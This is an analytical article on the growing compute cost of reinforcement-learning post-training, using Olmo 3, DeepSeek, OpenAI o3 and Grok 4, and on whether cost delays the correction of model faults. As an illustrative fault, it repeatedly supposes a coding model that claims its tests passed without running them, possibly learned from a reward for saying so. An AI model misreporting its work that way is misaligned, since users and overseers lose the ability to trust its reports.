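# Rising compute costs of post-training and how often AI models are corrected

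## Post-training, its cost, and the argument that cost delays correction

A large language model is a computer program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but has no consistent way of answering questions. Post-training, which covers all later training, teaches the model to answer questions, follow instructions, refuse certain requests and, in the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024, work through a problem at length before replying.

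Post-training used to be the cheap part of training a model, but reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that produces reasoning models, has made it expensive. This has led to an argument that rising costs delay corrections. If a developer finds a bad habit in a model after release, and removing it means rerunning a large and costly part of the training, the developer has a reason to wait and fix it along with other faults in the next major release. As costs rose, users would live with known faults for longer. The argument may well be wrong, because it depends on the cost of a correction, and the cost of the original training is only a loose guide to that.

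### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish enough for outsiders to follow a model through every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models released with their weights, data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The larger version has 32 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. Two short stages then completed the base model, one on 100 billion tokens weighted toward mathematics, code and similar skills, and the other on another 100 billion tokens that included many long documents.

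The team then post-trained the base model in three steps to produce a reasoning version called Think. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model on examples of the desired outputs, in this case with long written-out reasoning. The second was preference tuning, which used pairs of better and worse answers to the same request to shift the model toward the better ones. The third was reinforcement learning (RL). A second version, Instruct, answers without the long reasoning and went through a lighter sequence of the same steps.

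RL differs from the other two in that the model produces its own training material. Nathan Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, boils the method down to a cycle: sample several answers to each of many questions, adjust the weights toward the correct ones, and go round again over the same questions. One of his examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program picks the final number out of the response and awards 1 point if it is 77 and nothing otherwise. For code, the program runs a set of tests instead. (An older form of RL, which rewards answers that people prefer, usually needs a second model to do the judging, because nobody can write a short program that recognizes a helpful explanation.)

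Each complete attempt at a question is called a rollout. In the variant that DeepSeek made popular, which Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* explains step by step, the model generates a group of rollouts for each question. The training program scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the spread, so a rollout counts as good only if it scored above the group's average. A question that every rollout gets right or every rollout gets wrong therefore gives the model nothing to learn from. Developers drop such groups and generate new ones, as Lambert describes in the 2026 lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, so the computation used for the dropped groups is wasted.

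Repetition makes this training expensive. Supervised fine-tuning typically goes through its examples once or twice, but Lambert says this kind of RL may return to the same questions hundreds or thousands of times, with the model writing new attempts each time. He recalls that Yann LeCun compared machine learning in 2016 to a cake on which RL was only the cherry, and argues that RL has since become a "load-bearing component" of training at the frontier.

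### How deep a correction goes

A coding model might, for example, report that its tests passed when it never ran them. The developer can add a sentence to the instructions that precede every conversation, telling the model to run the tests first. Or it can add a filter, a separate program that compares the model's claim with the log and blocks the reply if they disagree. Neither measure needs training, but neither removes the tendency, so the fault may return when the model fails to follow the instruction or the filter misses a case.

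A deep correction changes the weights. The lightest kind starts from the released model's checkpoint and trains on a modest number of examples of honest reporting. But if the habit came from the original RL, because the scoring program gave points for saying that tests had passed, the developer may not trust light retraining to fix it. The developer may instead go back to the checkpoint from before RL, repair the scorer and run the RL again. A fault that began in supervised fine-tuning could require going back further, and one that began in the pre-training data could in principle require starting over. Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced, so changing an early stage generally means redoing the later ones. It may also mean searching for new settings. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times because, they explain, RL theory is too limited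 to predict which settings suit a given base model.

Olmo 3 shows roughly how much these depths differ in cost. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the GPU-hours of each part of the 32-billion-parameter pipeline. Ettinger and colleagues also report that after the first release they continued their best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which produced version 3.1 of the Think model. The GPU-hours for that row below are the run's length in hours multiplied by the number of GPUs. The dollar column uses their price of $2 per GPU-hour.

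| Part of Olmo 3 32B | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training specific to Instruct | 7,128 | $14,000 |
| Post-training specific to Think | 96,561 | $193,000 |
| 21 further days of RL for Think 3.1 | about 113,000 | $226,000 |
| Base model, including shared supervised fine-tuning | 1,120,912 | $2.24 million |

The team ran none of these jobs to remove a fault, so the table doesn't list the costs of actual corrections. It does show that "retraining the model" can refer to jobs that differ in cost by a factor of more than 150, and that a developer with saved checkpoints has some choice about which job to run.

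### Counting the computation

The usual unit of computation in a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Let N be the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for each token. In many recent models, N is much smaller than the total number of parameters because each token passes through only some of the network.

To generate a token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or about 2N FLOP for N active parameters. Training on a token requires the same forward pass, plus a backward pass that calculates how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about 4N FLOP, bringing the total to about 6N FLOP per token. Pre-training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP.

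RL involves both generating tokens and training on them. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, counts compute as 2N for every forward token plus 6N for every token trained on. A token that the model generates and then trains on once therefore takes 8N, and a token in a discarded rollout takes 2N. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the computation behind AI models, normally counts generation as the forward pass of training, which gives 6N in total. It made an exception for DeepSeek, whose design roughly doubles the compute needed for generation at the lengths involved. The two conventions differ by about a third, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

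Epoch AI estimated the RL compute for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters. Microsoft ran 90 steps of RL, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts at every problem. At about 10,000 tokens per attempt, a figure Epoch AI took from the middle of a graph, the total is about 460 million tokens. That requires about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (6 × 14 billion × 460 million), less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used for pre-training. The figure is a little misleading, because Microsoft had first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and the estimate leaves out the RL that made those examples possible. Epoch AI is unsure what should count as reasoning training when so much of the work can move into supervised fine-tuning.

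### Why a FLOP of RL costs more than a FLOP of pre-training

Developers pay for processors by the hour, whether or not the processors are busy. To get from FLOP to money one needs the utilization, the fraction of a processor's peak speed that the workload achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, use this conversion:

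cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They assume a utilization of 0.15 to 0.35 for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and 0.05 to 0.20 for RL. Their appendix has a still lower range for RL, 0.01 to 0.10.

RL does worse because so much of it is generation. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to fetch all the weights from memory to do a small amount of arithmetic. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang et al., 2026) describes generation as limited by memory, whereas training is limited by arithmetic. In training, the tokens already exist, so the processor can work on thousands at once. Generating many rollouts together helps because they can share each fetch of the weights, but rollouts finish at different times, so each fetch serves fewer of them as the batch shrinks.

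Stragglers delay training because, in the conventional arrangement, every GPU must finish generating before any of them starts to train. On a set of mathematics problems, Jacob and colleagues found that 99 percent of responses stayed within about 20,000 tokens, while the longest ran to 28,000. On a database-query task with several turns and calls to outside tools, 99 percent of rollouts finished within 36 seconds on one cluster, while the last took 157. Idle GPUs and small batches together took up 17 to 40 percent of the GPU-hours in each step, and the system reached 57 to 83 percent of the throughput that the team considered attainable. Those percentages are not utilization as defined above, since even the attainable throughput includes much slow, memory-bound generation. Tools add further delay because, as *JigsawRL* (2026) describes, they usually run on ordinary processors or remote servers,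 leaving the GPU idle until the reply arrives. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that generation takes 70 to 80 percent of total post-training time in typical tasks.

Engineering can recover part of the loss. Jacob and colleagues built a system that lets idle GPUs begin training on finished rollouts while others are still in progress, and it ran up to 1.36 times as fast as the conventional arrangement. Other developers let generation continue on slightly outdated weights. The Olmo team did this and took several other measures, but according to Morrison and colleagues, its training GPUs still stood idle about three quarters of the time because generating a batch took roughly eight times as long as training on it.

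RL's cost relative to pre-training is its relative FLOP multiplied by pre-training utilization and divided by RL utilization. If RL takes 20 percent of the pre-training FLOP and runs at half the utilization, it costs 40 percent as much as pre-training. Half is a reasonable guess, since the utilization ranges in Denain and Wu's main text have midpoints of 0.25 for pre-training and 0.125 for RL. Their appendix, however, treats each range as the 10th and 90th percentiles of a skewed distribution, which gives medians near 0.23 for pre-training and 0.03 for RL. With those medians, the same RL would cost about 1.4 times as much as pre-training. Whether RL costs less or more than pre-training can therefore depend on RL utilization, which almost no developer publishes.

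Figures for Olmo 3 allow a rough check of the appendix's range for utilization during RL. Morrison and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Think model trained on about 18.7 billion tokens during RL. At 8N FLOP per token, that is 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half a percent of the 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP that 5.5 trillion tokens of pre-training require. Yet post-training for Think took 9 percent as many GPU-hours as the pre-training run. This comparison somewhat understates RL's utilization, because the hours include preference tuning and the FLOP count leaves out discarded rollouts. But those two factors probably don't account for a gap of about twenty to one, which implies a utilization of perhaps 1 to 3 percent, toward the bottom of the appendix's range. Early in 2025 Epoch AI calculated that the RL for DeepSeek's R1 would match pre-training in GPU-hours only if its utilization fell to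 about 5 percent, and dismissed figures that low as unrealistic. The Olmo 3 results make them look more realistic, at least for a team without a frontier laboratory's engineers.

### Three ratios that reports confuse

Statements about how much of "the compute" goes to post-training can refer to at least three different fractions.

The post-training ratio, r, is post-training compute divided by pre-training compute. Post-training's share of total training compute is r/(1+r). The two are nearly equal when r is small but diverge as r grows. At r = 1, post-training takes half of the total, and the share cannot exceed 100 percent however large r becomes. A report that post-training is "40 percent of compute" could therefore mean an r of 40 percent, which is a share of 29 percent, or a share of 40 percent, which is an r of 67 percent. Both r and the share can be measured in FLOP or in GPU-hours,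 and for RL the two measurements may differ several times over.

The remaining fraction is the share of a developer's total research spending that went to compute for the final training runs, both pre-training and post-training. The total includes trial runs, failures and models that were never released. Denain and Wu estimate this share at between about 10 and 23 percent for three companies.

All three are available for Olmo 3, in GPU-hours. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, r is 8.6 percent and the share of total training is 7.9 percent. Both figures depend on what counts as post-training. Morrison and colleagues count the supervised fine-tuning that both versions share as part of the base model. If everything after the main pre-training run counted as post-training, r would be about 16 percent. Across the whole Olmo 3 family, final runs used 18 percent of the 8.34 million GPU-hours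 and development used the other 82 percent. RL, including its own experiments, accounted for 17 percent of the total. Correct accounts of this one project could therefore give figures of 8, 9, 16, 17 or 18 percent.

The research fraction directly affects the cost of a correction. More than nine tenths of the compute for Olmo 3's post-training stages went into finding out what worked. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), puts the cost of developing a recipe at easily 10 to 100 times that of the last few runs. A developer avoids most of this cost if it can repeat a known recipe with one change, but if it must first work out how to remove the fault, it may have to repeat much of that research before even a short corrective run.

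### The batching argument

Batching means holding back fixes so that many go into one training run or release. The argument that rising costs will encourage it has four premises:

1. Post-training is growing costlier.
2. A deep correction requires the developer to repeat much of it.
3. The developer pays for the repetition once, however many fixes it includes.
4. The developer weighs that payment against the harm of waiting.

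If all four hold, developers should correct their models less and less often, and fix more faults each time.

The easiest part of the argument to accept is that post-training is getting more expensive. Post-training Olmo's Think model used 17 times as much energy as post-training its Instruct model, and Morrison and colleagues expect longer reasoning and heavier tool use to raise the cost further. It is harder to establish how much and how quickly the cost has risen at the largest developers.

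The argument that cost delays correction relies on the doubtful claim that a correction repeats much of post-training. That is true if the developer must return to a checkpoint from before the RL. But if a corrective run on the finished model is enough, the size of the original RL run hardly matters. The further 21 days of training that produced Olmo 3.1 built on the existing run. They were expensive because the team wanted a stronger model, which is a more open-ended goal than removing a particular fault.

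Combining many fixes in one run saves processor time, since a few hundred more examples barely lengthen a large run. It saves less of the other work, because somebody still has to write the examples or the scoring program for each fix, and check that the fix worked and broke nothing else. Ettinger and colleagues found that testing checkpoints took up a larger proportion of resources in post-training, partly because reasoning models write long answers. Developers also have a reason to keep batches small, because fixes can interfere with one another and a developer that changes thirty things together may struggle to tell which one caused a new problem.

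When deciding whether to correct a model, a developer weighs the cost against the harm to itself, such as lost customers, bad publicity or legal trouble. Harm to other people may count for little. A developer could therefore wait longer than the public would like even where correction is cheap, and compute costs would not explain that delay.

### The best interval between corrections

In a simple mathematical version of the argument, one retraining costs K dollars, faults appear at a steady rate of λ per month, and each unfixed fault costs h dollars per month. The developer retrains every T months and fixes every fault it has found.

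The developer pays K once every T months, so retraining costs K/T per month. In each interval λT faults appear. A fault that appears just after a retraining waits almost the full T months, one that appears just before the next waits hardly at all, and the average wait is T/2. The harm over one interval is therefore h × λT × T/2, and dividing by T gives the harm per month. The total is

average monthly cost = K/T + hλT/2

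The first term falls as the interval lengthens and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −K/T² + hλ/2, to zero gives the interval with the lowest cost:

T* = √(2K/(hλ))

This is the economic order quantity formula from inventory theory, applied to retraining. The production engineer Ford W. Harris derived it in 1913 for a firm deciding how many parts to order at a time, when each order carries a fixed charge and parts in storage cost money. Here retraining corresponds to placing an order, and the accumulated unfixed faults correspond to the parts in storage.

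The numbers in the following table are invented, with λ at 4 faults a month throughout.

| Cost of a retraining (K) | Harm per fault per month (h) | Best interval (T*) | Faults fixed together | Average monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $250,000 | 0.63 months (19 days) | 2.5 | $0.63 million |
| $2 million | $250,000 | 2 months | 8 | $2 million |
| $20 million | $250,000 | 6.3 months | 25 | $6.3 million |
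| $20 million | $2.5 million | 2 months | 8 | $20 million |

K is the cost of the correction. The pessimistic version of the argument assumes that a correction costs as much as the original RL run, so a $20 million run means a $20 million correction and a wait of half a year. If a corrective run costs a hundredth of that, the developer should retrain about every 19 days, and the cost of the original run no longer enters the calculation. Testing the argument therefore requires evidence of what corrections have cost, and evidence that original runs have become enormous is not enough.

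Because of the square root, the best interval also grows more slowly than K. A tenfold rise in K lengthens the interval only about 3.2 times, and a hundredfold rise lengthens it ten times. h may rise too, because a model with more users, or with more freedom to act on its own, does more damage per fault. If K and h both rise tenfold, the best interval doesn't change, as the last row of the table shows.

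The formula gives every fault the same h, but real faults vary widely in how much harm they do. If the harm from one fault before the next scheduled retraining would exceed K, the developer does better to retrain at once and leave the other faults for later. Batching, where it happens, should therefore mostly affect minor faults.

Instructions and filters, by contrast, lengthen the best interval between deep corrections. If a filter removes three quarters of the harm that faults cause before they are corrected, h falls to a quarter of its value and the best interval doubles. The deep correction then comes later because the stopgap works well, even though training costs the same.

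Retraining also takes time. According to Lambert's textbook, the extra weeks of RL behind Olmo 3.1 were a substantial burden, more in time than in total compute. In the formula, if a run takes an extra month to train and test, every fault lasts a month longer, which adds hλ to the average monthly cost but leaves T* unchanged. Fixes can therefore be slow to arrive even at a developer that pays almost nothing for processors.

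For these reasons, a long wait alone is poor evidence for the batching argument. Missing the optimal interval also adds fairly little cost. With K at $2 million, a developer that retrains every four months instead of the optimal two pays only 25 percent more. It can schedule retraining around a product launch, a rival's announcement or staff holidays and lose little. Showing that compute cost delayed a fix would require a developer that gives cost as the reason, a correction known to be expensive relative to the harm it was meant to stop, or at least intervals that lengthen as corrections become more expensive.

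## DeepSeek's published figures, from R1 to V4

Most developers near the frontier disclose little about their post-training costs. The main exception is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its models' weights along with detailed papers. Its figures start with R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, for which post-training cost about 5 percent as much as pre-training. By December 2025 the ratio was above 10 percent. DeepSeek described how it post-trained V4, its 2026 model, but gave no cost.

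### R1: an estimate and a later disclosure

DeepSeek built R1 on the base model of its earlier V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Epoch AI calculates that pre-training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.66 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, at a cost of $5.3 million if each GPU-hour cost $2.

DeepSeek did not at first publish a cost for the RL, so Epoch AI estimated one from a figure of about 2 trillion generated tokens. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, with 37 billion active parameters, the RL took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI rounded this to 6 × 10²³, about 20 percent of pre-training compute, and put the cost at about $1 million. That is also about a fifth of the $5.3 million pre-training cost, so the estimate implies about the same hardware utilization for RL as for pre-training.

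DeepSeek's own figure turned out to be much lower. The R1 paper later appeared in *Nature*, and the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a table of training costs. The largest item is R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained from the V3 base with RL alone. It took 512 GPUs about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours, which is 3.8 percent of V3's pre-training. Creating data for supervised fine-tuning took another 5,000 GPU-hours and training R1 itself took 41,000. The total of 147,000 is 5.5 percent of pre-training and cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. (It leaves out preliminary experiments on a smaller model.)

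The training settings in the same paper explain most of the gap. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of 5.3 million rollouts. Rollouts would have had to average 376,000 tokens to reach 2 trillion in total, but DeepSeek capped them at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that. The table below shows what different token counts would imply, given that the run took 101,000 GPU-hours.

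| Tokens generated for R1-Zero | FLOP | Share of pre-training FLOP | FLOP per GPU-hour, relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion (Epoch AI's figure for R1) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 18% | 4.7 |
| 211 billion (every rollout at the cap) | 6.3 × 10²² | 1.9% | 0.5 |
| 53 billion (10,000 per rollout, an assumption) | 1.6 × 10²² | 0.5% | 0.13 |

The first row is impossible or nearly so, because RL would have had to run almost five times as efficiently as pre-training. The last row is probably nearest the truth. If so, the estimate overstated the number of tokens nearly 40 times and efficiency about eight times. These errors partly cancelled, so the estimated cost was about five times too high. R1-Zero's utilization would then be about 4 percent of the processor's 16-bit peak, compared with 34 percent for V3's pre-training. The 4 percent figure is slightly below the 5 percent that Epoch AI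 had dismissed as unrealistic.

R1's cost is more useful for the batching argument, because R1 was partly a repair of R1-Zero. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek went back to the V3 base, fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and ran RL again with an extra reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. It then used the resulting model to help produce a larger set of examples, fine-tuned the base again on those, and ran a second RL stage of 1,700 steps. All of this, including producing the data, took 46,000 GPU-hours, or $92,000.

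The move from R1-Zero to R1 is an imperfect example of a correction, because R1-Zero was an experiment and DeepSeek also wanted R1 to write better and to be more helpful and less harmful. Still, discarding the RL and starting again from the base model should be an expensive way to correct a model, and R1 cost less than half as much as the run it replaced.

### V3.2: above 10 percent, but of what?

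V3.2 came out in December 2025 and is the same size as V3. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) argues that open models were falling behind closed ones partly because their developers spent too little on post-training. It reports that V3.2's post-training budget was more than 10 percent of the cost of pre-training.

The paper doesn't specify which pre-training. DeepSeek built V3.2 from V3 through an intermediate version, V3.1-Terminus, whose base checkpoint it trained on a further 944 billion tokens to introduce a less compute-intensive form of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones). If the 10 percent is measured against V3's original run, post-training took more than 266,000 GPU-hours, or about $530,000. Including the further 944 billion tokens raises the threshold only to about 283,000. But if the 10 percent is measured against the further training alone, the threshold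 is only about 17,000 GPU-hours, less than half of R1's own run. That would hardly cover the several large RL runs the paper describes, so the comparison is much more likely to be with the original run, with or without the later training.

The numerator is also imprecise, because the paper applies the same 10 percent once to post-training as a whole and once to RL alone. It is unclear whether the figure includes the specialist models described below. The 10 percent is also a ratio of costs, not FLOP. If V3.2's RL ran at a utilization similar to R1-Zero's, the ratio in FLOP would be much lower, perhaps 1 or 2 percent.

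Part of the larger budget went into longer RL runs, which DeepSeek first had to make stable. It kept the group-based method it had used for R1, though V3.2's version only subtracts the group's average from each score and no longer divides by the spread. A common cause of instability is that the model being updated is not quite the model that wrote the rollouts. DeepSeek generates a large batch and uses it for several updates in a row, so by the later updates the weights have already moved. The software for generation also differs slightly from the software for training. The paper describes four remedies:

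- The training program ignores below-average rollouts that have become too unlikely under the current weights. The model learns well from its own mistakes, but mistakes it would no longer make can destabilize it.
- The two programs can send the same token through different experts, as the selectively used parts of the network are called. DeepSeek records the choice made during generation and reuses it in training, a step it found crucial.
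- Generation often rules out very unlikely tokens. Training now applies the same restriction.
- A penalty keeps the model from straying too far from a reference version of itself. The old way of estimating it could give enormous weight to tokens that the model had almost stopped producing, so DeepSeek corrected the formula.

The rest of the budget went on a wider range of tasks, especially tasks for agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. DeepSeek assembled about 85,000 of these agent tasks. Some 50,000 involved web search, and nearly 25,000 involved repairing real software, with tests to check the repair. Another 4,417 came from 1,827 environments that an AI agent had built from scratch, including the database, the tools, the task and the program that checks the answer. In one task, which is hard to solve but easy to check with a short program, the model must plan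 a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a hotel, restaurant or attraction, and with limits on the second day's spending that depend on the price of that night's hotel.

On 50 of these tasks, an earlier version of V3.2 succeeded 12 percent of the time on its first attempt, compared with 62 percent for the best closed model. Training on the invented tasks also improved scores on three tool-use benchmarks, while RL on search and coding alone did not. Preparing the tasks also used computation, because DeepSeek kept only those that the model could solve at least once in 100 attempts. That required more than 440,000 attempts for the tasks it kept. It is unclear whether the 10 percent includes these attempts.

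### V4: separate specialists, merged into one model

DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. Pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as for V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the post-training at length but does not give its GPU-hours, token counts or cost in dollars. If the ratio of post-training to pre-training compute had stayed the same as for V3, post-training compute would have tripled.

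A single DeepSeek cluster runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at a time, which suggests a large operation. Sandboxes are isolated environments in which agents can execute code during training and testing. DeepSeek has also cut the cost of each rollout. At a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27 percent as much computation per generated token as V3.2, and many of its weights are stored at lower precision. A given budget therefore buys more RL than it did in 2025, so a cost ratio alone, even if DeepSeek published one, would understate how much the training had grown.

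The change in how DeepSeek assembles the model matters more for corrections. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate copies of the base model with RL in six areas, including mathematics, programming and agentic search. It used these specialists to generate training examples for the final model, which then went through a joint RL stage covering all areas. For V4, DeepSeek again trained specialists, each with its own supervised fine-tuning and RL, but replaced the joint RL stage entirely with on-policy distillation.

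In on-policy distillation, the final model (the student) writes its own rollouts, and the specialist for that kind of task acts as a teacher. At each position in the text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. With more than ten teachers, the quantity that training reduces is

L = Σ wᵢ × D(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

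where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and wᵢ is the weight given to teacher i. The student gets guidance on every token, whereas ordinary RL gives it one score for a whole rollout.

This arrangement would let a developer retrain one specialist without retraining the others. Suppose V4's coding specialist had learned to claim that tests passed when it hadn't run them. DeepSeek could fix the scoring program and retrain only that specialist. But all the specialists shaped the released model's single set of weights, so DeepSeek couldn't just swap in the retrained one. It would also have to run the merge again, or at least continue it with the retrained specialist as a teacher.

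How much compute this saves depends on how much the merge uses. If each of n specialists uses S and the merge uses M, the whole process uses nS + M and a repair uses S + M. With ten specialists and a merge that uses as much compute as one of them, a repair takes 18 percent of the compute of the whole process. If the merge uses as much as all ten together, a repair takes 55 percent. DeepSeek has not published M. Distillation uses slightly more compute per token than RL because the teacher also has to process the student's text, but it may need far fewer tokens.

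Retraining one specialist would not remove a fault that all of them inherited from the base model, a fault in a scoring method that several of them shared, or a habit that arose in the merge. DeepSeek writes that its new training systems substantially speed up the cycle of model releases, but it presents this as a benefit for development in general and gives no example of repairing a single specialist.

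### Models that borrowed their reasoning

Two other reasoning models of 2025 had much smaller ratios than R1. RL for Nvidia's 253-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100 hours. Epoch AI converts this to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 30 percent utilization, which looks high in light of R1-Zero. Nvidia derived the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pre-training took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the ratio is about 0.4 percent. The ratio for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was below 0.01 percent.

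Neither figure shows that a model can be trained to reason with almost no compute. Microsoft fine-tuned its model on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia fine-tuned its model on reasoning from R1. Nvidia's ratio is also low because Llama's pre-training took over ten times as much computation as V3's. Its RL used about as many GPU-hours as everything in DeepSeek's table for R1, yet its ratio is more than ten times smaller. Meta had paid for Llama's pre-training, and when a company starts from somebody else's base model, the post-training ratio is a very poor measure of its own spending.

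### How far the series generalizes

On the most likely reading, DeepSeek's post-training grew from 147,000 GPU-hours to more than 266,000 in about eleven months, a factor of at least 1.8. If R1-Zero is counted as research rather than post-training, the factor is at least 5.8. Both factors are minimums, because "more than 10 percent" sets no upper limit. The growth is real in absolute terms, since the two models are the same size and pre-training compute had barely changed.

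Even so, repeating all of V3.2's post-training at the 10 percent threshold would cost DeepSeek only about half a million dollars in processor time. It would take about 22 days on the 512 GPUs that trained R1-Zero. If DeepSeek had a reason to hold back fixes in 2025, it was probably the time more than the money, although the estimate leaves out the research needed to find a fix.

DeepSeek's costs are likely to be well below those of closed developers, because it has less compute and has to economize. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes Chinese and open-model companies as poor in compute, and notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two such companies, combined. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. The ratio does not carry over to closed developers either. Heavier spending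 on RL would raise it, but a more expensive base model would lower it, and DeepSeek's papers can't show which effect is larger.

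## Reinforcement learning at pre-training scale in OpenAI's o-series and Grok 4

The largest closed developers do not publish token counts or GPU-hours for their RL. Outsiders have a few ratios that OpenAI and xAI disclosed at product launches, some inferences from charts, and estimates that rest on several assumptions. The ratios suggest that their RL compute has grown much faster than DeepSeek's. In July 2025, xAI said that Grok 4's RL matched its pre-training in scale. Five months later, DeepSeek said that its post-training had cost more than a tenth as much as pre-training.

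### From o1 to o3

OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, four months after o1. At the launch, the company showed a chart of scores on AIME, a difficult math competition, against training compute. On the chart, the final version of o3 appears at ten times the compute of the final version of o1. The presenters didn't explain what kind of compute it showed.

Epoch AI infers that the chart's compute axis shows only RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, yet it solved around 25 percent of the problems. If the axis included pre-training, a model with so little compute would probably have solved almost none. OpenAI would also have had to make many versions of o1 from barely pre-trained base models, which would be an odd way to develop a product. If the axis shows only RL compute, the left end of the chart is a fully pre-trained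 model early in its RL training.

In its written announcement, OpenAI (2025) described retracing the scaling path of pre-training, "this time in RL", and adding an order of magnitude of training compute. OpenAI therefore disclosed the tenfold increase, but that the increase went into RL is still an inference, though the wording removes most of the remaining doubt. OpenAI has not disclosed the starting amount of compute.

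Epoch AI used R1 as a rough baseline because its benchmark scores were close to o1's. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also describes the two models as apparently similar in scale. But Epoch AI's estimate for R1, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, was probably far too high. A figure of 1.6 × 10²² FLOP fits DeepSeek's later disclosure better, and would put o3 at about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP and perhaps $2 million. That is probably too low, since o1 cost much more to run than R1 and so is probably a larger model that needs more compute for each rollout. Still, the estimate is far below the largest training runs of the time, which exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

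In his essay, Amodei likewise wrote that all players were still spending little on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He said companies were working quickly to raise the amount to "hundreds of millions and billions". He didn't tie the smaller figures to any model, and his view of other companies was presumably a guess. He disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so a $1 million RL stage would have added only a few percent.

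### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claimed to have closed the gap six months later. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. xAI wrote that the run used over ten times as much compute as before, and credited a sixfold gain in training efficiency and a much larger collection of tasks with checkable answers, many of them outside math and coding. The Information reported the comparison more exactly, as ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces a chart from the launch video with pre-training compute in white and RL compute in orange, and takes it to mean that the two had become about equal.

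These disclosures are imprecise, and other remarks at the launch fit them badly. According to R&D World, Musk said that training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4. If Grok 4's pre-training was the same size as Grok 3's, and its RL used as much compute as its pre-training, then Grok 3's RL would have been a tenth of pre-training. Total compute would have risen from 1.1 to 2 times the pre-training compute, a factor of 1.8. Musk's second tenfold step therefore probably refers to RL alone. xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed that the company used ten times as much RL compute as any rival, but he can hardly have known this, since rivals keep their figures secret.

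"At pretraining scale" is also ambiguous, because xAI didn't specify whether it was comparing FLOP or GPU-hours. By Denain and Wu's utilization figures, RL that uses as many GPU-hours as pre-training performs about one-eighth to one-half as many FLOP.

Outside estimates cover only the model as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100s, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It scaled up from what is known about Grok 3's training, using an assumed multiplier based on xAI statements that it calls often vague. It calculated the cost from rental prices of about $2 per GPU-hour, and again from the depreciation of purchased hardware plus the cost of power. The two methods agree, but this does not confirm the number of hours, because both use the same figure for it.

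Epoch AI doesn't divide the hours between pre-training and RL. The table below uses Epoch AI's total to show the split that different readings of xAI's phrase would imply.

| Reading of "at pretraining scale" | RL's share of GPU-hours | RL GPU-hours | RL cost | Days on 200,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: half the GPU-hours of pre-training | 33% | 82 million | $163 million | 17 |
| Equal GPU-hours | 50% | 123 million | $245 million | 26 |
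| Equal FLOP, RL at half the utilization | 67% | 164 million | $327 million | 34 |
| Equal FLOP, RL at an eighth of the utilization | 89% | 219 million | $436 million | 46 |

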